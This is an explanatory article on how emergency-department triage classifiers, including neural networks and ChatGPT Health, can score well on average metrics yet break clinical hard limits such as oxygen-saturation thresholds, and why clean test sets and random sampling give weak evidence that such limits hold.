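# How accurate neural triage classifiers break clinical hard limits, and how regional verifiers find the failures

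## What a triage classifier decides and what a hard limit forbids

Emergency departments triage patients on arrival, sorting them by urgency so that those in most danger get care first. A nurse usually does this within minutes, based on the patient's complaint, appearance and vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation). Oxygen saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. A finger clip estimates it, and the reading for a healthy adult is usually 95% or more.

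The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) ranks patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it. The Manchester, Canadian and Australasian scales also have five levels, but unlike the ESI, they tie each level to how long a patient can wait for a doctor.

A triage classifier is a model that assigns or recommends one of these levels for an arriving patient, using much the same data. Developers train it on records of past visits, adjusting it until its outputs fit what happened to those patients. The model can be right about nearly every patient and still give a low priority to one who, under a clinical rule, must never wait.

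### From measurements to an urgency level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that three emergency departments in one US health system adopted between 2021 and 2023. Its inputs are age, sex, how the patient arrived, five vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From these it computes the probability that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, the probability of emergency surgery, and the probability of admission to hospital. If either of the first two probabilities reaches a fixed threshold, the system recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it applies fixed thresholds to the probability of admission to recommend level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation and can choose a different one.

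The thresholds are a separate choice from the model. A probability of 0.35 doesn't determine a patient's priority until someone decides where "emergency" begins. A lower cut-off moves more sick patients to the front, along with more who could have waited, while a higher one keeps the queue moving but leaves some sick patients waiting in it. Under-triage means giving a patient a lower urgency than their condition calls for, and over-triage means giving a higher one.

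This example uses ten invented patients to illustrate the usual performance measures. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and the cut-off for an emergency is 0.50.

| Patient | Oxygen saturation | Score | Needed emergency care? | Class assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 0.92 | Yes | Emergency |
| B | 97% | 0.81 | Yes | Emergency |
| C | 89% | 0.74 | Yes | Emergency |
| D | 84% | 0.35 | Yes | Can wait |
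| E | 93% | 0.55 | No | Emergency |
| F | 96% | 0.30 | No | Can wait |
| G | 98% | 0.22 | No | Can wait |
| H | 95% | 0.15 | No | Can wait |
| I | 99% | 0.10 | No | Can wait |
| J | 97% | 0.05 | No | Can wait |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. Here it is 8 out of 10, or 80%, because the model under-triages D and over-triages E. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the model identifies, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the model correctly classifies as able to wait, here 5 out of 6.

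The area under the curve (AUC), also called the C statistic, measures only how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the cut-off. It is the fraction of all pairs of one true emergency and one patient who could wait in which the emergency has the higher score, with ties counting half. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The model ranks all of them correctly except D (0.35) and E (0.55), so the AUC is 23/24, or about 0.96. A model that scored patients at random would get about 0.5.

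A classifier with an excellent AUC of 0.96 still leaves patient D in the waiting room. Lowering the cut-off to 0.33 would correct that decision but leave the AUC unchanged. Accuracy can also be high when a model misses every critically ill patient. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 visits to one Boston hospital and found that 6.1% ended in death or in intensive care within 24 hours. A model that labelled every patient safe to wait would have been 93.9% accurate.

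### How under-triage is counted, and what it costs

Human triage is the baseline, and it misses many serious cases. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) looked back at 5,929 patients in 21 Californian emergency departments who turned out to have bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta, or a major heart attack. By the study's criteria, nurses using the ESI had under-triaged 36.7% of them. After adjustment for other differences, patients with a torn aorta spent a median of 359 minutes in the department if they were under-triaged and 295 if they were triaged correctly. The researchers found no meaningful delay for heart attacks. They suggest this is probably because all 21 departments had a standing protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram, so patients got the decisive test within about five minutes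 whatever level the nurse had assigned.

The rate of under-triage depends on which visits researchers divide by. Nguyen counted a visit as under-triaged if the nurse had assigned level 3, 4 or 5 and the patient then died or went to intensive care within a day. Per 100 visits of any kind, there were 1.42 such errors among patients aged 80 and over and 0.55 among those aged 18 to 64, because the older patients were far more often critically ill. Among only the visits that ended in death or intensive care within a day, the under-triage rate was slightly lower for the older group, at 11.1% compared with 14.0%.

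Studies also define under-triage differently. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% across four prospective studies. The study with the lowest rate counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees. No prospective primary-care study of a machine-learning system met the reviewers' criteria.

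### How well current models do

There is more evidence for hospital emergency departments, though still less than the number of published models would suggest. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies. Only four, all in adults, measured the prediction of critical illness similarly enough to combine. Their pooled AUC was 0.874. Individual models ranged from 0.860 to 0.894, compared with 0.740 to 0.797 for conventional triage of the same patients. The four results differed by much more than chance would explain, and the reviewers' prediction interval for the AUC in a new setting runs from 0.803 to 0.922.

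The models rank patients better than the scales they were compared with, at least on past records. Ashour and colleagues warn that an AUC does not show whether a model is better at the cut-off a hospital would use, and most of the studies did not report sensitivity and specificity together at a stated threshold. Using a scenario model, the reviewers estimate that the classifiers would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures are projected from assumed thresholds and illness rates and have not been observed in patients.

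According to a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates, Nover and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1.8 million past visits to predict which patients would need a hospital bed, a task related to triage. They tested it prospectively on 46,912 new visits in the autumn of 2024. The model was 85.4% accurate and 70.8% sensitive, so it missed nearly three in ten of the patients who were admitted. The nurses' own predictions were 81.6% accurate and 64.8% sensitive.

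The system that Levin and colleagues describe has been in live use, where its published gains are in patient flow. After its introduction, the share of visits assigned to the low-urgency levels, 4 and 5, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. Some of the researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. The before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out the effects of other changes over the same months, although the researchers adjusted for several. More important here, these figures don't show whether any patient sent to the low-urgency levels had a reading that should have kept them out, which a hospital would want to know after such an increase.

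### Hard limits, soft limits and the word "consider"

The terms "hard limit" and "soft limit" are familiar from infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. A modern pump stores a library of drugs with permitted dose ranges. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, but the nurse can confirm the dose. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a different one.

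In triage, a soft limit is a threshold that prompts a warning or a second look, which staff may override. A hard limit is a rule with no exceptions within its stated scope. The scope can be narrow, such as newborns only or pregnant patients only, but the rule applies to every patient within it, regardless of their other characteristics.

Few thresholds in the real scales are hard in this sense. The best known in the ESI are the "danger zone" vital signs, which are limits on heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The nurse checks them at the last step of the algorithm, after judging that the patient needs no lifesaving treatment, is not otherwise high-risk and belongs in level 3. *Appendix B. ESI Triage Algorithm, v. 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) gives the instruction for a patient beyond one of these limits as "Consider uptriage to ESI 2", so a nurse who considers it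 and decides against it has followed the rule.

The same page has firmer wording a few lines further down. For a baby up to 28 days old with a temperature above 38.0°C, the instruction is to "assign at least ESI 2". For a baby between one and three months old with the same temperature, it is to "consider assigning ESI 2". Only the first instruction can serve as a hard limit as written.

Oxygen saturation appears in two places in ESI version 4, with different force. It is one of the danger-zone signs, and the notes by the ESI Triage Research Team (2004) also list a saturation below 90% among the conditions that call for immediate lifesaving care, along with a missing pulse and stopped breathing. Anyone turning "the ESI limit for oxygen" into a rule for a machine has to specify which one they mean.

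The current ESI, version 5, renames the last step "high-risk vital signs", and its handbook puts more weight on abnormal readings in patients who first seemed less urgent. The step still appears to call for judgement. *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (ACEP Now, 2023) described severely abnormal vital signs under the ESI as a signal that level 1 or 2 "should be contemplated". The printed thresholds have also needed correcting. The Emergency Nurses Association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) includes the removal of a stray "less than" sign before the age band "1–12 months", an error that a nurse would ignore but a program would not.

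One rule in the version 5 handbook comes close to a hard limit. A pregnant or recently delivered patient with a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two numbers) below 90 or above 150 "should be designated an ESI 2 even in the absence of other symptoms". The rule applies however well the patient looks. It can't be read literally, though, because the handbook assigns patients who need immediate lifesaving treatment to level 1, so the rule has to mean "level 1 or 2".

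Only some of its criteria for injured patients are definite. A fall of 20 feet or more, or ejection from a vehicle, warrants level 2, but the injuries that warrant it only "may include" a penetrating wound to the chest or abdomen in a patient with stable circulation.

NEWS2 is an early-warning score that the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017 and that British hospitals use widely. It gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points according to how abnormal the reading is. A 3 on any single sign requires an urgent review by a clinician, who then decides whether to escalate care. The score does not fix the patient's urgency.

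A hospital that wants hard limits for a classifier will therefore find few ready-made. Mostly it has to take a threshold where staff now use their judgement and set a point beyond which no judgement is allowed.

### An average against a rule for everyone

A hard limit requires the same output for every input in a region, which is a set of possible inputs defined by ranges. An example is the rule "oxygen saturation of 85% or below is always an emergency", where "emergency" means the model's most urgent class. Its region contains every patient with a saturation of 85% or below, whatever their age, heart rate, complaint or other inputs. The rule is invented for illustration and is not clinical guidance. A real one would have to account for particular patients, such as those whose lung disease keeps their saturation permanently low.

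The model classed patient D in the table as "can wait" despite a saturation of 84%, which breaks the limit. D also needed emergency care, so this was also under-triage. The two errors can occur separately, because researchers usually judge under-triage by what the patient turned out to need, while the limit depends only on the reading. If D had recovered in the waiting room and gone home, a study based on outcomes would have recorded no error, but the model would still have broken the limit. A patient with normal readings and a torn aorta can also be badly under-triaged without the model breaking any limit on vital signs.

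A model could miss every patient the hard limit exists to protect and still score well. Suppose a department sees 10,000 patients, of whom 600 are critically ill, close to the proportion that Nguyen found. Twenty of the 600 arrive with a saturation of 85% or below, and the model classifies all twenty as safe to wait. Its accuracy is 0.2 percentage points lower than if it had caught them. The AUC falls more, but even if the model scored those twenty below every patient who could safely wait, the loss could not exceed 20/600, or about 0.033. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst of the four models that Ashour and colleagues pooled.

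Accuracy, sensitivity and AUC are all averages over the patients in a data set, so a rare failure barely changes them. The classifier breaks the hard limit if it gives the wrong class to even one possible patient in the region, including patients whose combination of age, pulse and complaint doesn't appear in the data set.

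## How a classifier learns to break a limit while scoring well

A network can learn to break a hard limit even if its code has no mistakes. The training procedure, the hospital records and the arithmetic inside the network can each cause the error, and the usual test scores may stay high or even improve as a result.

### Training minimises an average

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output for each past patient with the outcome in the record and computes a penalty, called the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss over all patients, and repeats this many thousands of times. The calculation includes no clinical rule unless the developers add one.

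The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy. If the network gives probability p to the class that turned out to be correct, the loss for that patient is −ln p, so it is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 1.05 when p is 0.35. For N patients, training minimises

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose one visit in 50,000 is by someone like patient D, who arrived with a saturation of 84% and got a score of 0.35. Correcting every such failure would raise the model's accuracy by 0.002 percentage points. Raising these patients' scores from 0.35 to 0.95 would lower the average loss by about 1/50,000, or 0.00002. The average loss would fall slightly more if the model's probability of the correct class rose from 0.90 to 0.90002 for everyone else.

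A large network may have enough capacity for both improvements. But developers normally stop training when the loss on a separate group of patients no longer falls, and a change of 0.00002 is too small to notice in that measurement. A training set of 20,000 visits would probably not contain such a patient.

Rare outcomes contribute little to an average, so developers often give them extra weight. If 6% of 50,000 visits are emergencies, there are 3,000 of them. Weighting the two classes so that each makes up half of the total raises our one patient's share from 1/50,000 to 1/6,000. This helps emergencies as a group, but patients with very low saturation and otherwise ordinary readings are still a tiny part of that group.

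The record may not mark the patient as an emergency. Everything above assumes that it does, so that training at least pushes the score in the right direction.

### Records show what happened after treatment

Triage depends on what would happen to a patient who had to wait, but a hospital record shows what happened after staff treated the patient, often within minutes if a reading alarmed them. If someone arrives with an oxygen saturation of 84%, gets oxygen at once and goes home the next day, the record shows low saturation followed by a good outcome.

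Suppose that 20% of patients at 84% would die if they waited, but staff treat them immediately and only 2% die. Patients at 91% worry the staff less and get slower care, and 4% of them die. A model that reproduces these records perfectly will rank the patients at 84% as safer.

The best-known case comes from a US research project in the 1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared several kinds of model in a 1997 paper, *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality*. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, reports that a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's data sets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted inputs.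 On another data set, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

Another model in the comparison produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had relied on the rule to send people with asthma home, they would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept those patients' death rate low.

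The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same asthma pattern, because it was trained on the same records, but they could not read its rules to check. Some accounts wrongly attribute the asthma rule itself to the network. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although they could have corrected the network for asthma, they had no way to find other similar patterns it might contain.

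Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed the pneumonia data using a model with a separate risk curve for each input. The asthma pattern reappeared. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because these patients sought care earlier and got more of it.

Benjamin Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues looked for such effects more widely in a 2022 preprint, *Death by Round Numbers*. Using readable models on four medical data sets, they found risk curves that jumped at round numbers, which they attribute to doctors starting treatment at those values. A patient just short of a treatment threshold can then have a worse outlook than a slightly sicker patient just beyond it. Some curves turned downwards, so that patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, had a higher risk of death than patients with severely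 raised levels. The researchers argue that any accurate model will learn these patterns from such data, including models whose curves nobody can inspect.

This is a particular problem for hard limits, because hospitals tend to set them at readings that already make staff act fast. Treatment has therefore improved outcomes most for patients beyond the limit, so the records understate their danger the most. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospital will not reveal the error, because their outcomes reflect the same treatment effects. A model that gives asthma patients a low risk of death will score better on such a test than one that does not.

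The extent of the problem depends on the outcome that developers choose. Levin and colleagues' triage system predicts death or intensive care as a single outcome, so an asthma patient who survives in intensive care still counts as critically ill, but one who recovers in the emergency department before anyone requests an intensive-care bed does not. Developers could instead train the network to predict the level that the triage nurse assigned. The nurse decides this before treatment, but the network would then learn nurses' mistakes, including the under-triage that Sax and colleagues found among patients with three high-risk conditions.

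### One reading can offset another

A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a reassuring value for one reading can offset a worrying value for another. Developers usually want this, because a single odd reading in an otherwise well patient is often harmless. But a hard limit must apply regardless of the other readings.

A toy model with only two inputs is enough to show the conflict. Let S be the oxygen saturation in per cent and H the heart rate in beats per minute. The model computes

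z = −3.2 + 0.28 × (95 − S) + 0.05 × (H − 80)

and turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The cut-off for an emergency is again 0.50, which corresponds to z = 0.

If patient D has a saturation of 84% and a heart rate of 70, z is −0.62 and the score is 0.35, so the model classifies D as able to wait. With the same saturation and a heart rate of 100, z is 0.88 and the score is 0.71, so the model classifies D as an emergency. The model's limit for oxygen depends on the heart rate. At a saturation of 84%, it raises the alarm only if the heart rate is above about 82. At a heart rate of 50, it raises the alarm only if the saturation is below about 78%.

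A clinician who checked this model's two weights one at a time would find nothing wrong. A lower oxygen saturation always raises the score, so the model is monotone in saturation, meaning that a worse reading never lowers the urgency. It still breaks the rule that 85% or below is always an emergency, so building a network to be monotone is not enough to make it respect a hard limit.

Training can produce weights like these for good statistical reasons. Many patients with a saturation of 84% and a calm pulse may have chronic lung disease and live with such readings every day. A few may be dangerously ill but taking a beta-blocker, a common heart drug that slows the pulse. If the model's inputs don't include the drug, it has to give both groups the same score, and the larger group mostly determines that score.

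In a network with several layers, the effect of one reading also depends on the other readings. The offset may then occur only in a small region of the possible inputs, for example among patients in their thirties with an ankle injury, and nobody would find it by looking at the weights.

### Few patients have extreme readings

Most patients in an emergency department have fairly ordinary vital signs. A network learning how risk changes with vital signs therefore has thousands of examples within the ordinary range, but few or none outside it.

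The network's output there depends on how it is built. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends. Training can adjust the bends and slopes only where they affect the loss on actual patients. Past the outermost bend, the function continues in a straight line indefinitely.

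Suppose the part of a network that handles oxygen computes

ReLU(95 − S) − 1.5 × ReLU(88 − S)

where a higher result means more danger. From 95% down to 88%, the result rises steadily from 0 to 7, as it should. Below 88% the second term takes effect and the result falls by half a point for every further point of saturation. At 80% it is back to 3, the same as at 92%. At 74% it is 0, the same as for a healthy person.

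The weight of 1.5 could come from very few patients. If most patients in the training data with a saturation just below 88% received oxygen quickly and did well, the line will slope the wrong way there, and the network will apply that slope to every lower value. Measurement errors can have the same effect, since a finger clip on a cold hand can give a very low reading for someone whose blood oxygen is normal.

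### Tests on synthetic patients

Researchers can look for these failures by running a trained model on made-up patient records with dangerous readings. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. Their main models use 48 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. This is a different task from triage, but the inputs include the same vital signs.

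The training data came from two collections of intensive-care records. MIMIC-III, from a hospital in Boston, supplied 21,139 cases, of which 13.2% ended in death. eICU, from many hospitals, supplied 30,681, of which 11.5% ended in death. The researchers concentrated on three models: a logistic regression; an LSTM, a small neural network that processes the measurements hour by hour; and a "channel-wise" LSTM, about twenty times larger, which processes each measurement separately before combining them. They also tested models based on decision trees and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For each model, they chose the alarm threshold that worked best on a separate group of real patients. In the single-reading tests, a predicted risk of death above 0.22 counted as an alarm.

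The researchers made the test patients from five real patients who had survived and whose readings were in the healthy range. They changed only one vital sign for the whole 48 hours, moving it step by step through the range found in the records. In other cases they changed two or six readings. In a further 970 cases they varied the score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by eye, verbal and motor responses.

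The researchers made the last 12 cases with gradient ascent, which starts from a healthy patient and repeatedly alters the readings in the direction that most increases the model's error. This produced patients who deteriorate over the two days. In total, the researchers created 177,507 test patients for the mortality models. Two doctors reviewed 18 of them, and the researchers labelled the rest using normal ranges from the medical literature. If a patient's readings stayed in a critical range, the label meant that the model should rate that patient's risk of death as high.

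The models missed 66% of the injuries in these synthetic cases, according to the paper's overall figure. The share of dangerous cases recognised differed greatly by model and by type of test.

| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading in a critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several readings in a critical range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Readings that gradually worsen | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

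The mortality models raised no alarm for a dangerously low breathing rate or for low blood glucose. The transformer responded to more of the abnormal readings than the LSTM, but it also failed on low breathing rates. Neither LSTM detected low oxygen saturation, although the logistic regression responded to it more strongly. When body temperature fell below 34°C, the channel-wise model's estimate rose no higher than 0.08, well below the alarm threshold.

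The two neural networks did better when several readings were abnormal than when only one was, as one would expect if normal readings offset a single dangerous one. Pias and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that several abnormal signs give a model more evidence.

The logistic regression did worse with several abnormal readings because its weights were negative for 13 of the 17 measurements, so raising those measurements lowered the predicted risk. When the researchers set six vital signs dangerously high at once, the model gave every one of these patients a lower risk than the healthy patient they had started from. Each input also has a single weight, so the model cannot treat both extremes of a reading as dangerous; if fast breathing raises the score, slow breathing has to lower it.

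An LSTM can in principle represent danger at both low and high values, and this one did so for systolic blood pressure. For most other readings, its risk curve was flat or moved in only one direction. The researchers found that most of the 16 units in one of its layers hardly responded to changes in glucose. They point out that most values in the training data cluster around the middle and few fall in the critical ranges.

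The coma-scale tests also produced reversals. The channel-wise model predicted a risk of 0.58 for a patient with normal eye and verbal responses and a motor score of 3 out of 6. When the motor score fell to 1, the worst possible, the predicted risk dropped to 0.01.

The team then tried the standard remedies for rare outcomes. They gave more weight in training to patients who had died, and they used two methods to add artificial examples of such patients. These changes improved results on a few tests and worsened them on others, but the models still failed to respond to many critical readings. One of the methods, SMOTE, creates each artificial patient from values between those of two real ones, so it cannot produce a reading more extreme than any already in the data.

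All the cases with altered vital signs come from five people, so the 177,507 tests are not all independent. The overall percentage also depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose to make. Virginia Tech's announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, claims that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if staff used such models. The study does not support this, because nobody knows how often patients like the synthetic ones arrive in hospitals.

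Some of the synthetic patients are also unlikely, such as one who can open their eyes and speak sensibly but cannot move at all. The researchers measured how far the test patients were from the training data using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount the values in one group would have to shift to match the other. The distance was 33.4 for patients with several altered readings, compared with 12.4 for an ordinary test set from the same records. The researchers consider poor performance this far from the training data somewhat expected, but unacceptable in clinical use because real patients could have such readings.

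The labels pose a deeper problem. The models estimate the risk of death for patients in intensive care, where staff can correct low blood glucose in minutes, so a low estimate for a patient with low glucose may be accurate. In effect, the test required every critical reading to raise an alarm, a hard limit that no one had trained the models to meet.

The study's cancer tests show the problem more clearly. One network they tested was closer to a triage classifier, with a fixed list of inputs and two layers of 20 ReLU units. The researchers trained it on data from 248,751 breast-cancer patients to predict five-year survival. In the synthetic tests, they counted death as the correct prediction for every patient with a tumour of grade 2 or above. But about 81% of the patients with grade 3 tumours in the real data survived, so the network's failure to predict death for most synthetic grade 3 patients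 is poor evidence that it was wrong.

Even so, the mortality models are not a reliable way to enforce a clinical limit. One synthetic patient is enough to show that a model breaks the limit if a real patient could have the same readings, and the study has many plausible candidates with low oxygen or slow breathing. The study tested only some combinations of readings, so it cannot show how many others fail.

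### A comparison with language models

Pias and colleagues suggest that language models might do better, because they have probably absorbed basic medical knowledge as well as patient data. One of the first tests of a consumer product gives this idea some support, but the product also made errors like those of the smaller networks.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched in January 2026. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the problem. The prompt required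 ChatGPT Health to choose one of four triage levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels in advance.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. This widely reported figure comes from only four vignettes, built on two conditions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the failures. The other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The tool made no such error in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta).

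The asthma patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The version with readings included a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which is a warning sign. A person having an asthma attack normally breathes fast enough to lower the level, so a raised one suggests that they are tiring. In its written explanations, ChatGPT Health identified the sign but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A reassuring finding outweighed one that should have decided the case, much as a normal pulse outweighs low oxygen in the toy model. However, the explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

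The ketoacidosis results are closer to an example of a broken hard limit. The researchers treat the condition as an emergency by definition, and the 16 variants that included laboratory results all gave the same values. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the tool under-triaged five of these variants but none of the 16 that gave only symptoms. In some of its explanations, the tool cited normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring. The numbers are too small to establish that the laboratory results caused the errors, and a language model can also give different answers to the same prompt.

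A similar reversal affected the crisis-line banner that ChatGPT Health is supposed to show when a user describes suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal lab results. For another patient, it appeared more often with the results than without them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very mild and very severe cases may be too rare in the model's training data, which would match the fourth cause above. But the model's perfect score on textbook emergencies suggests a narrower explanation. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the tool struggled with cases involving an "element of time", where the danger depends on how the illness will develop.

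An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading about how ChatGPT Health performs in practice. The company also said it had designed the tool for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it at the time, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The study's prompt did rule out clarifying questions.

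A later replication gives this objection some weight. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not retest ChatGPT Health, and they used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words, the models under-triaged in 50% of responses if they could answer in free text and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

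In every free-text failure, the researchers scored the recommendation as "within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high, but the scale had no level for such advice. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

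The physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. This is one physician's opinion against that of three in the original study, but asthma accounted for most of the reported failures. The 52% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often language models miss emergencies in general. The errors on ketoacidosis are harder to dismiss, although the six newer models sent those patients to the emergency department every time they had to answer with a letter.

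Newer models still under-triage some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* benchmarked models on respiratory questions and found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

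## Why a clean test set does not show that the limit holds

A hospital would normally look for such failures by running the classifier on past visits that the developers kept out of training. This is easy for a hard limit, because nobody needs to know what happened to the patients afterwards. A program finds every patient with an oxygen saturation of 85% or below and counts those the classifier did not class as emergencies. A single such patient proves that the classifier breaks the limit, but a count of zero is much weaker evidence that the limit holds, and its strength depends on how many patients with low oxygen the test set contains.

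### What 20,000 clean visits show

Suppose the test set has 20,000 visits, and in 60 of them the patient's saturation was 85% or below. Suppose also that the classifier breaks the limit in one visit out of 50,000 on average. The chance of getting through 20,000 visits without a failure is

(1 − 1/50,000)^20,000 ≈ e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67

so this classifier has a 67% chance of passing the test. A department with 50,000 visits a year could then expect about one failure a year from a model with a perfect test record.

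Only the 60 patients with low oxygen could have revealed the fault. The limit does not apply to the other 19,940 visits, although they make the test look thorough. At the same proportion, 50,000 visits include 150 patients with low oxygen, so the classifier fails one in 150 of the patients the limit is meant to protect.

The hospital doesn't know this rate and has to work backwards from the clean result. Let p be the true failure rate among patients with low oxygen, and n the number of them in the test set. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

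(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. No patient in any series had lost a limb or died because of damage to a major blood vessel, but they calculated that the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 based on one series and 12 in 100 based on another.

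For our 60 patients, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. A classifier could pass this test and still send one in 20 patients with dangerously low oxygen to the waiting room. Dividing by all 20,000 visits gives a bound of about 1 in 6,700, which sounds safer but describes the same risk. In a year of 50,000 visits, either bound allows seven or eight failures. Drug-safety specialists face the same choice of denominator, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies both to the whole sample and to subgroups, such as one age group in a trial.

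| Patients at or below the limit, none misclassified | 95% upper bound on their failure rate | Visits needed if 0.3% of patients are at or below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million |

A department with 50,000 visits a year would need 20 years to collect a million visits. Several hospitals could pool their records, but even a bound of 1 in 1,000 is loose for a rule with no exceptions. If 1,000 departments of this size used the classifier, they would see 150,000 patients with low oxygen a year, and the bound would allow 150 failures among them.

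These bounds also assume that the test patients are a random sample of future patients, so they may not hold at another hospital, or at the same hospital after it changes its oxygen sensors. The bounds do not hold if the developers find a failure, adjust the model and test it again on the same visits, because the developers have then fitted the model to those visits.

### Random inputs inside the region

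Developers can make up patients with dangerous readings, as Pias and colleagues did, instead of waiting for real ones. The simplest way is to choose each reading at random from its permitted range, run the classifier, and repeat.

Random sampling within a region finds large faults with few samples. The toy model in the previous section, which lets a slow pulse offset low oxygen, breaks the limit in about a tenth of the region where saturation is between 70% and 85% and heart rate is between 40 and 180. A random sample of fifty patients from that region has a better than 99% chance of including a failure.

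A fault may be much smaller if it depends on several readings at once. Suppose the classifier fails only when each of eight readings lies in a particular tenth of its range. The fault then fills (1/10)^8 of the region, or one hundred-millionth. A test on a million random patients has about a 1% chance of including one who triggers the fault. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a 95% chance requires about 300 million patients.

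That number is still manageable for a small network, since a computer that classifies a million patients a second would need five minutes. If the fault depends on twelve readings instead of eight, the same computer needs about 35 days. If it depends on eight readings but each must lie in a particular hundredth of its range, the computer needs about 950 years.

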